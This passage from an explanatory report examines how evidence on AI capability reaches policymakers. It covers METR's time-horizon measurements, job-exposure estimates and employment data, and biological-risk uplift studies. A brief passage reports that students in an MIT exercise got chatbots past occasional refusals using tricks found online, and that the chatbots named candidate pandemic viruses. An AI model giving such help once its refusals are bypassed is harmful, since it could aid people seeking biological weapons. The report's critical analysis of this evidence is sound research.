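Witkin's strongest objections concern the people METR timed. The 97 tasks had 286 successful attempts, or about three each. METR found most of the engineers through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower engineer earned more. It also offered bonuses for finishing and for being fastest, but Witkin argues that most people were too unlikely to win the speed bonus for it to change their behaviour. That is a guess about motives, and he has no timings from engineers paid another way.

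He does have evidence that familiarity matters. When METR tried its method on real issues from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired ones. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5's tasks, the 4 hours 49 minutes would shrink to between 16 and 58 minutes for an experienced insider. METR replies, in effect, that it never meant the insider. On its page, it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and concedes that its times probably overstate what experts need. That comparison is legitimate as long as it is stated with the number, but in the 2025 comment METR wrote only of "an expert".

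### Does the growth rate survive?

Defenders of the graph usually argue that policymakers should care about its slope. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it would delay any milestone by about two years.

Witkin answers that the errors need not be uniform. Anyone can do a ten-second task in about ten seconds, whereas a specialist might finish a "ten-hour" task in two hours. Overestimates that grow with task length would make progress look faster than it is. For example, suppose METR's one-minute tasks are timed correctly but its 1,000-minute tasks take 250 minutes. A model series that appears to have gone from one minute to 1,000 would then have achieved eight doublings instead of ten. Growth would still be exponential, but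 the doubling time would be nearly nine months instead of the measured seven.

The pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler tested this kind of error in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026). The analysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Witkin expects the true horizons to be shorter, so the increase from counting failed attempts is evidence against his view.

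The check is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the code is public and anyone can rerun it. Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR has underestimated how long the long tasks take, and the true trend is steeper. Witkin suspects instead that the long tasks looked longer than they are because engineers were working outside their specialities. METR could help settle this by releasing the data. Measuring more completion times would help even more, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in the January 2026 suite have measured times.

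Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that difficulty for a model rises steadily with each doubling of human time. They fitted the relationship without assuming its shape and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for models, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did, and put some models' horizons outside METR's confidence intervals.

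Neither reanalysis disputes the exponential growth. Estimates of each model's ability, plotted without converting them into human time, fell almost exactly on METR's trend. But both reanalyses assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times measure what they are meant to, which Witkin contests. They also don't address contamination. If newer models were trained on more of the published solutions than older ones, part of the rise comes from memorization.

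METR's own data offer less confirmation than they seem to. The horizons from the enlarged suite mostly agree with the earlier ones, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that both releases share, so the second is not an independent replication. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. Replying to a reader on Transformer, Witkin objected that annotators had guessed many of the human times in those fields and that AI companies train their models heavily for all these tests.

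The defence holds up well for past progress on tasks like METR's. Only a strong, one-sided error could mean that growth was really slow, and nobody has yet demonstrated an error of that kind. The defence is weaker for forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models that describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Forecasts depend just as much on the period used to estimate the trend. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

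### The November 2026 update

The shorter figure comes from METR's latest results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues replaced the nearly exhausted task suite on 20 November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

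Progress on this kind of task has been faster than forecast. Kwa's straight-line projection put the one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. A horizon of one 40-hour week is about two doublings short of that, which would take about seven months at the new rate and 14 at the old one. An official who had dismissed METR's 2025 comment because of its missing qualifiers would have badly misjudged the direction and speed of change in software.

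Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal reports, because few organisations can pay several engineers to spend a week or more on a test. This weakens the new figure, as it did the old one to a lesser degree. News coverage has also muddled the comparison. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper gave seven months, and the four-month figure describes more recent models. A reader who trusted the article would think that the pace had hardly changed.

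METR also added tasks that require judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. With so few judgment tasks, though, nobody can say how quickly models are improving at them, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

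This gap matters for policy because the most alarming forecasts concern AI systems that take over AI research. That research involves writing code and also choosing what to work on, which the software horizon covers far less well.

### Wider and stricter tests

Other tests come closer to ordinary work or set a stricter standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, a sixteenfold rise in about a year.

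By 2026 the 2.5% figure was out of date and no longer showed that AI can't do paid work. But the same announcement lists about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model with a time horizon of about a working week, which means it still fell short of the professional on nearly four in five freelance projects. The long time horizon and the 21% are compatible because the tests cover different work and clients reject things that an automatic test accepts.

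Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. An agency that chose between them by that index would have missed the 17-point difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which fits METR's results on judgment. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor. Epoch's tasks come from a single employer with high standards, so the results are weak evidence about work in, say, a tax office.

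*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people. The researchers built its 544 questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the same weakness shortened METR's horizons for computer use. Because the questions started from known failures, the 14% shortfall overstates how often these models fail on easy questions in general. The drop still shows that a model scoring 97% on a single try may not be 97% reliable in use.

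Data from inside AI companies might settle how far test results apply to real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap. At 80% success, time horizons derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google.

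Those ratios are less direct than they look, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index instead of using measured ones. The companies' tasks are also an unusual sample, since employees pass on whatever they need done, and some of it may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. A ratio well under 33 could still matter to an agency planning its staffing. Anthropic has published less of this kind of data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of what METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

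### Questions about coverage and reliability

Officials can test a time-horizon estimate, or any other claim about what work AI can do, by asking a few questions. Whoever makes the claim should be able to answer most of them from the underlying paper in an afternoon.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which tasks did the model attempt, and which parts of the job do they leave out? | A list or random sample of the tasks, set against the duties in the claim, with the missing ones named |
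| Who decided that an attempt had succeeded? | The scoring method, plus a check by people who would have to use the result |
| Whose working time or quality is the comparison? | The people's experience, their familiarity with the project, how many attempted each task, and which figures are estimates |
| How often does the model succeed, and does it fail on the same tasks each time? | Success rates at the level the job requires, with results from repeated runs and reworded tasks |
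| How uncertain is the figure? | An interval, the number of tasks near the claimed length, and the effect of other reasonable methods |
| Does the claim describe the past or the future? | The models and dates behind the trend, and forecasts from more than one starting point |

METR's 2025 sentence could have been acceptable with a few more words. METR could have written that the best models succeeded about half the time on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled contractor new to the project around 50 minutes. The same conditions would then have applied to its forecast about month-long tasks. Officials would have had a less dramatic claim, but one that has held up well.

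An agency considering a model for a particular job can often test it on the tasks a study didn't cover. Suppose a benefits office wants a model to sort incoming letters and can tolerate one error in a hundred. It could draw 300 varied letters at random from its own files, have experienced staff sort them, and compare the model's results with theirs. If the model makes no errors, the office has fair evidence that it meets the standard for letters of that kind. If it makes six, the likely error rate is between about 0.7% and 4%, and the office should keep a person checking the sorted letters while it tests a larger sample.

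## From exposed tasks to lost jobs

A forecast of what AI will do to employment has to cover every task in every occupation, and nobody can test models on all of them. Economists instead take a government list of tasks and have people, or a language model, judge which ones AI could speed up by a set amount. A job's exposure score is the share of its tasks judged to meet that threshold. The score is not a forecast of job loss, although politicians and journalists have used it as one.

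### How exposure studies work

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, a preprint from March 2023 that *Science* published the following year. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that then listed 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. They chose one of three labels:

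- E0: the model would not save that much time, or would lower the quality.
- E1: a chat interface like ChatGPT would be enough.
- E2: the model would need extra software built around it, which might not exist yet.

The main score, β, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half weight. A stricter score, α, counts only E1 tasks, and a looser one, ζ, counts both in full. For example, a job with two E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and four E0 tasks is 20% exposed on α, 40% on β and 60% on ζ.

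Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks themselves, along with contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They admit that this group knew language models better than it knew most of the occupations. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately and gave the same label as the humans about 66% of the time. On the loosest score, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the humans rated 15 that way. A slightly different prompt lowered GPT-4's average β score from 0.33 to 0.26.

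The abstract's main result is that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks "affected", and about 19% could have at least half "impacted". The 19% depends heavily on how much weight E2 tasks get. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% do if E2 tasks, which require additional software, count in full.

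Eloundou and colleagues state in the abstract that they do not predict when any of this will happen. They explain only later that exposure makes no distinction between "labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so a reader who stopped at the abstract could easily take "impacted" to mean "lost". They also warn that if jobs do not break down into separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

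### The Senate report's 97 million jobs

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). Its subtitle warns that AI and automation "Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs in a Decade". The exact figure is 97 million, and the staff reached it in four steps:

1. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 15,638 O\*NET tasks from 774 occupations. It judged whether AI or automated machines could do each task within ten years: not at all, partly, with a human involved, or fully.
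2. They averaged the ratings into an automation score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice.
3. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced.
4. They multiplied that percentage by the occupation's 2023 employment and added up the results.

The HELP minority staff cite Eloundou and colleagues for the rating method but changed the question. The original raters judged whether a language model could save time, while the staff asked GPT-4.1 to predict ten years of progress in AI and robotics. With the new question, the staff project that 89% of fast food and counter workers will lose their jobs. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, the occupations that need the least preparation, including food preparation workers and dishwashers, averaged 6% exposure.

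The third step, which converts exposed tasks into lost jobs, gives the estimate most of its political force. The staff's account of their method gives no formula or evidence for this step. It also doesn't mention any human raters or a repeat with another prompt. If rewording the prompt changed GPT-4.1's scores as much as it changed GPT-4's, and job losses changed in proportion to the scores, the total would fall by about 20 million.

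The HELP minority staff cautioned that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the figure represents "one potential future in which corporations decide to aggressively push forward". The opening of the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, omitted that condition and warned that AI and automation "could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs". Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) kept the "could" and reported that the analysis came from ChatGPT, but its opening also omitted the condition.

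A rule against citing unreviewed research would not have helped here, because the staff cited the version of the exposure study published in *Science*. The weak step was their own inference from exposed tasks to lost jobs. They used the forecast to argue for a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots, among other proposals, but this is not evidence that the forecast changed any law.

### The Iceberg Index's 11.7%

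The same month, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) released a preprint, *The Iceberg Index*, from a project based at MIT. They matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations, which cover 151 million US workers. They estimated that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of the country's wages, or about $1.2 trillion. (Against the $9.4 trillion labour market they describe, 11.7% is closer to $1.1 trillion.)

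A skill counts as automatable in this index "if tools exist that language models can use to perform relevant tasks". The researchers did not test how well the tools work and leave measures of quality to future research. They describe the index as "maximum technical exposure" in one place and as a conservative estimate in another, so a reader can't tell whether it is more likely to overstate or understate exposure.

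Chopra and colleagues' validation is also limited because it used a narrower index of technology jobs, which covers 2.2% of wages. They sorted the states into three groups by predicted exposure and again by actual use of Anthropic's Claude, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. This result provides little evidence about the administrative and financial work behind the 11.7%.

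The abstract states that the index captures technical exposure, "not displacement outcomes or adoption timelines", and the main text adds that it does not predict "net employment effects". Fortune (2025) nevertheless ran the story under a headline that AI can already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce. CBS News' *AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce* made a similar claim, and explained only in its fourth paragraph that the study was not about how many workers AI has displaced or could displace. The index measures a share of wages, not a share of workers. If AI could do 11.7% of the work in every job, the index would be 11.7% even though AI could not do any whole job.

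This preprint has more direct links to government decisions than the Senate figure did. Its authors include a member of North Carolina's legislature and staff from Utah's AI policy office. Fortune reports, citing the project, that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah have begun using the project's platform to inform their workforce plans. This is evidence that the states use the platform, but it doesn't show whether the platform changed the design of any training programme.

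### One job with ten tasks

Forecasters can't read job losses directly off an exposure score. Suppose a firm has 100 bookkeepers who each do ten tasks, and each task takes four hours a week. If AI halves the time for five of the tasks, the job is 50% exposed. Each bookkeeper's weekly work falls from 40 hours to 30, so the firm could handle the same accounts with 75 people.

The firm might need even fewer bookkeepers. The rubric measures only whether AI saves at least half the time on a task, so the job would get the same score if AI did all five tasks unaided. The firm would then need 50 bookkeepers. But if only 40 of the 100 use the AI, the firm needs about 90.

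Demand can reverse the result. Suppose that wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on all its savings, so its price falls by 25%. The number of bookkeepers it needs is then

100 × 0.75^(1 − ε)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to a lower price. When ε is 1, the extra business exactly offsets the time saved.

| What happens to the 50%-exposed job | Bookkeepers needed |
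|---|---|
| AI does the five tasks completely, same demand | 50 |
| AI halves the time, everyone uses it, same demand | 75 |
| AI halves the time, 40% of staff use it, same demand | 90 |
| AI halves the time, price falls, ε = 0.5 | 87 |
| AI halves the time, price falls, ε = 1 | 100 |
| AI halves the time, price falls, ε = 1.5 | 115 |

The outcome also depends on when the tasks are done and who does them. If bookkeepers have to be available for client calls all day, the ten saved hours may come in scattered gaps, so the firm can't cut anyone. But if the five exposed tasks are the ones it gives to trainees, it may keep every experienced bookkeeper and stop hiring school leavers. Total employment would then barely change for a while, even though school leavers could no longer get into the job.

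The economist Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the gap between task-level results and economy-wide outcomes was the central analytical challenge. In July, the labour economist Liya Palagashvili described a job to a HELP subcommittee as "a bundle of tasks" and warned against equating task automation with job loss (*AI and the American Workforce*, 2026).

### What has happened to employment so far

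The most closely watched data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine* in August with records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' β scores. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The researchers found no evidence of widespread job displacement.

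Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the paper's headline figure is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Most of this gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

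Earlier versions of the paper reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the comparable figure for July 2025 at 15%, so the gap has widened by four points in under a year, not the six points an official would infer from comparing the old and new headline figures.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the case for blaming AI is flawed. According to Palagashvili, who drew on their work, job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates are one rival explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect overall employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In their August revision, they add that the gap kept widening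 long after rates peaked.

The critics have a strong case against blaming AI for everything that has happened since 2022, but a slump that began before ChatGPT does not easily explain why the gap widened after mid-2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

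Some of the missing young workers may also be working for themselves, which payroll records would not show. Palagashvili found that self-employment without staff rose by 20% in the ten most exposed occupations from 2022–2023 to 2025. Her testimony doesn't break that figure down by age, so it doesn't show whether young workers were part of the rise. She also cited a survey in which about 95% of firms that use AI reported no change in total employment. That is good evidence against mass layoffs so far, but a firm that replaced its trainees with experienced staff would also report no change.

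Call centres are a harder test for the optimists, since the HELP minority staff project that 83% of customer service representatives will lose their jobs within ten years. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, reported that the world's call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but does not prove that chatbots caused it.

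The fall is about 2% a year, whereas losing 83% in a decade would require a fall of about 16% a year. The two figures cover different places and periods, and the decline could accelerate. Some places have not seen a decline. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and the industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers that year. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in August that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast. Companies may be moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones even as the global total shrinks.

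### Exposure as an early warning

Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where buildings are at risk but not when an earthquake will happen. Unemployment figures arrive after people have lost their jobs, and a training programme can take years to set up. They write, "Policymakers cannot wait for causal evidence of disruption before preparing responses".

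The ADP data give this defence some support. Eloundou and colleagues published their scores in 2023, and three years later young workers have fallen behind in the occupations with high scores. If AI is even partly responsible, the warning was useful. But the same scores were a false alarm for experienced workers, who show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues narrowed the pattern down by adding data on how people use Claude. The declines were concentrated in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it.

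Exposure scores can also be too low. The 2023 raters had GPT-3.5-generation models in mind, and the Remote Labor Index shows that AI agents have since become much better at paid freelance work. Officials should therefore not tell workers in low-scoring occupations that they are safe. Stable employment figures up to June 2026 also don't rule out AI replacing many jobs later, because employers can take years to reorganise work around a new technology.

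Better data would make the warnings more useful. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI at work to federal surveys (Roll Call, 2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI's labour effects in the year to March 2026, including this one. The wording of the survey questions will matter. Palagashvili notes that reported use rose from 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI in "any business function" instead of only in producing goods or services.

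### Questions to ask of a job-loss figure

- What does the figure count? Tasks, hours, wages and people are different units, and the 11.7% became a claim about workers only when reporters changed the unit.
- Who rated the tasks, and how far does the total move with different raters or a different prompt? A figure from a single run of one model needs a range around it.
- Which step turns tasks into jobs? It should state what it assumes about adoption, demand and the work that remains, and give evidence for each.
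- Does the total subtract new jobs and growth in existing ones? If not, it is a gross figure and says nothing about unemployment.
- What is the comparison? "19% below" means below the path of less exposed young workers, not below last year's headcount.
- What should the employment data show in two years if the forecast is right? A loss of 97 million jobs in ten years averages nearly 10 million a year, so its authors should be able to say when the losses would start and in which occupations.

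## Baselines and the evidence on biological risk

A job-loss figure depends on what employment would have been without AI. Similarly, evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon depends on comparing what the same people can do with an AI system and with a search engine. Many of the best-known results instead compare the AI system's own score with that of human experts. Since 2023, US officials have heard both kinds of result, along with a famous one that had no comparison group.

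### AI against people, and people with AI

When AI is compared with a human baseline, the result depends on who the people were, what tools they had, how long they worked and what they earned for doing well. For instance, the engineers METR hired were far slower than the people who maintained the same code. A physician without the usual reference works sets a lower baseline than the same physician in a clinic.

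Measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the AI system, requires a counterfactual baseline, which is how well they would perform without it. A model may outscore every expert on a written test and still do little for a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer, while a model that is worse than any expert may help the same novice a great deal because the novice knows so little to begin with.

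Uplift can be a difference or a ratio, and the two can give opposite impressions. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 can complete a dangerous task with an internet search, and 4 in 1,000 can with AI. A witness could correctly tell a committee either that AI makes success four times as likely or that it adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success. Researchers often report a third number, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success with and without AI. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. All three rows below have the same odds ratio.

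| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 points | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

A small difference in success rates can still matter. If 1,000 people attempt the task in the first row, AI raises the expected number of successes from one to four, which is alarming if each success could kill thousands of people. Officials therefore need the success rates with and without AI, from which they can calculate the other measures, and a rough estimate of how many people would try.

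### A checklist for human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory to write *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They used the checklist to review 115 published human baselines and found widespread shortcomings. It covers five stages of the work:

- Design: people and models should attempt the same questions, or the people should get a representative sample of them. The researchers should try the test out first and recruit enough people to detect the difference they care about.
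- Recruitment: the paper should define the population it means by "experts" or "humans", and explain how the researchers found and screened participants.
- Execution: instructions, tools and effort should be comparable, or the paper should explain why they differ.
- Analysis: the same scoring rule should apply to both sides, with a margin of error for each.
- Documentation: other researchers should be able to see the participants' qualifications, time, pay and instructions, and the data where privacy allows.

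Documentation takes the least effort, but researchers often skip it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds per image or ten minutes.

For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a similar reporting standard. It asks AI developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers without a baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three gave several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details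 were missing from every report.

### The MIT classroom exercise

The study that introduced many US lawmakers to this subject had no baseline of either kind. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four people. Each group had an hour to find out whether GPT-4 and other chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them.

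No group worked without chatbots, so the exercise can't show what the chatbots added. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues write that the chatbots pointed to published laboratory instructions detailed enough that a user would have little need for a chatbot to explain them, though nobody attempted any laboratory work. A control group with only a search engine might or might not have found the same instructions within the hour.

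The preprint states its limits plainly, but only near the end. The methods section calls the study "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Another passage says that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". The abstract omits both statements and says the results suggest chatbots will make pandemic-capable viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

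The exercise was good evidence for the narrower claim that the chatbots' safeguards were weak. One group met no refusals, and the other two got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online. Showing that safeguards can fail takes only a few examples and no control group.

### How the exercise reached Congress

On 18 July 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and public health threats. One would have required a federal risk assessment and the other a preparedness strategy. The announcement from Markey's office (2023) doesn't mention the MIT study, but *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Budd's office, cites it as background. Budd's office attributed the study to MIT students, who were actually the participants, and said they found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses highlighted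 as pandemic threats". The preprint had only warned that AI "threatens to allow" something like this.

That same week, a Senate committee advanced a larger bill containing some of Senator Edward Markey's provisions on health risks from AI, according to his office. The announcement does not link the committee's decision to the study.

On 7 September, Senator Joe Manchin opened a hearing of the Senate energy committee by reading almost word for word from the preprint's abstract. He then asked to enter the paper in the record (Manchin, 2023, *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing*), and nobody objected, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. Manchin said that the participants were a class of students, but he did not mention the lack of a control group or the statement that chatbots could not yet guide a novice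 to a pandemic. Outside Congress, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* went further, saying that the students had shown they "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour".

No public document connects the preprint to President Biden's executive order on AI in autumn 2023. The order asked for an assessment of how AI might help people develop biological weapons, which the Department of Homeland Security delivered in April 2024, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). The preprint's senior author, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, may have influenced officials by another route. Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, describes a separate demonstration that Esvelt helped prepare in 2023 and that a colleague took to a White House meeting. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also warned a Senate panel about AI and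 bioweapons on 25 July 2023, but The Washington Times (2023) reports that he drew on six months of Anthropic's own work with biosecurity experts.

Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025, and it was referred to committee (U.S. Senate, *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats*, 2025). The press release from Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), repeats the 2023 description of the MIT study but doesn't mention a controlled study that had been public for a year by then. For both bills and the hearing, the documents show only that the preprint was cited.

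### RAND's controlled study

The controlled study came from RAND, a US policy research organisation. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to play a hostile group planning a biological attack. There were 15 teams of three (Walsh, 2024), and 12 of them made up the main comparison (*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*). Eight of those had a chatbot and the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two sets.

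This was a much better design than the classroom exercise, but it had only four control teams. With eight teams against four, a standard statistical test needs a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a gap that large, the average AI-assisted plan would be better than about 97% of the unassisted ones. RAND could easily have missed a smaller but still worrying effect. The report also didn't name the chatbots, so outsiders can't tell which models the result applies to.

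RAND's conclusion was broader than its evidence. Walsh, discussing the limits of such studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of terrorists or other non-state groups using biological weapons. But the teams only wrote plans, and nobody tested whether AI would help them carry one out. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, more cautiously judged chatbots to be on par with ordinary web searches for this kind of research "in certain circumstances".

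A year later, RAND published an opposing view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues from examples of models' advice that AI can already guide motivated users towards such weapons. Models had improved in the meantime, so the two RAND papers don't necessarily contradict each other. But examples of good advice don't measure uplift. Officials who cite "RAND" for either position should name the paper and its date.

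### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, mostly from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of them correctly. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

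The test conditions were reasonable. The experts could use the internet but not chatbots or colleagues, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Each question listed 4 to 10 statements, and an answer earned credit only if it picked out exactly the true ones. This strict scoring helps explain how qualified virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong. The 94% is o3's rank among the experts who took the test, not its score, and o3 got more than half the questions wrong.

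Later accounts of the figure left out some of these details. Zhang and colleagues write that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists "in providing practical assistance", although the test involved ticking statements and nobody received any assistance. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated the 94% figure as evidence about AI and biological weapons. In December 2025, Pannu told a House subcommittee that "some LLMs now outperform expert virologists" (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). Pannu made clear that this claim came from a benchmark of virology knowledge, and named other tests on which AI still fell short, such as one of how well agents analyse biological data without help.

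Pannu asked Congress to fund the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track the benefits and risks of AI in biology. The virology result is a good reason to grant that request, but it is weak evidence of how many more people could now make a virus, because the test included no novices and none of the participants used AI.

### Two studies from 2026

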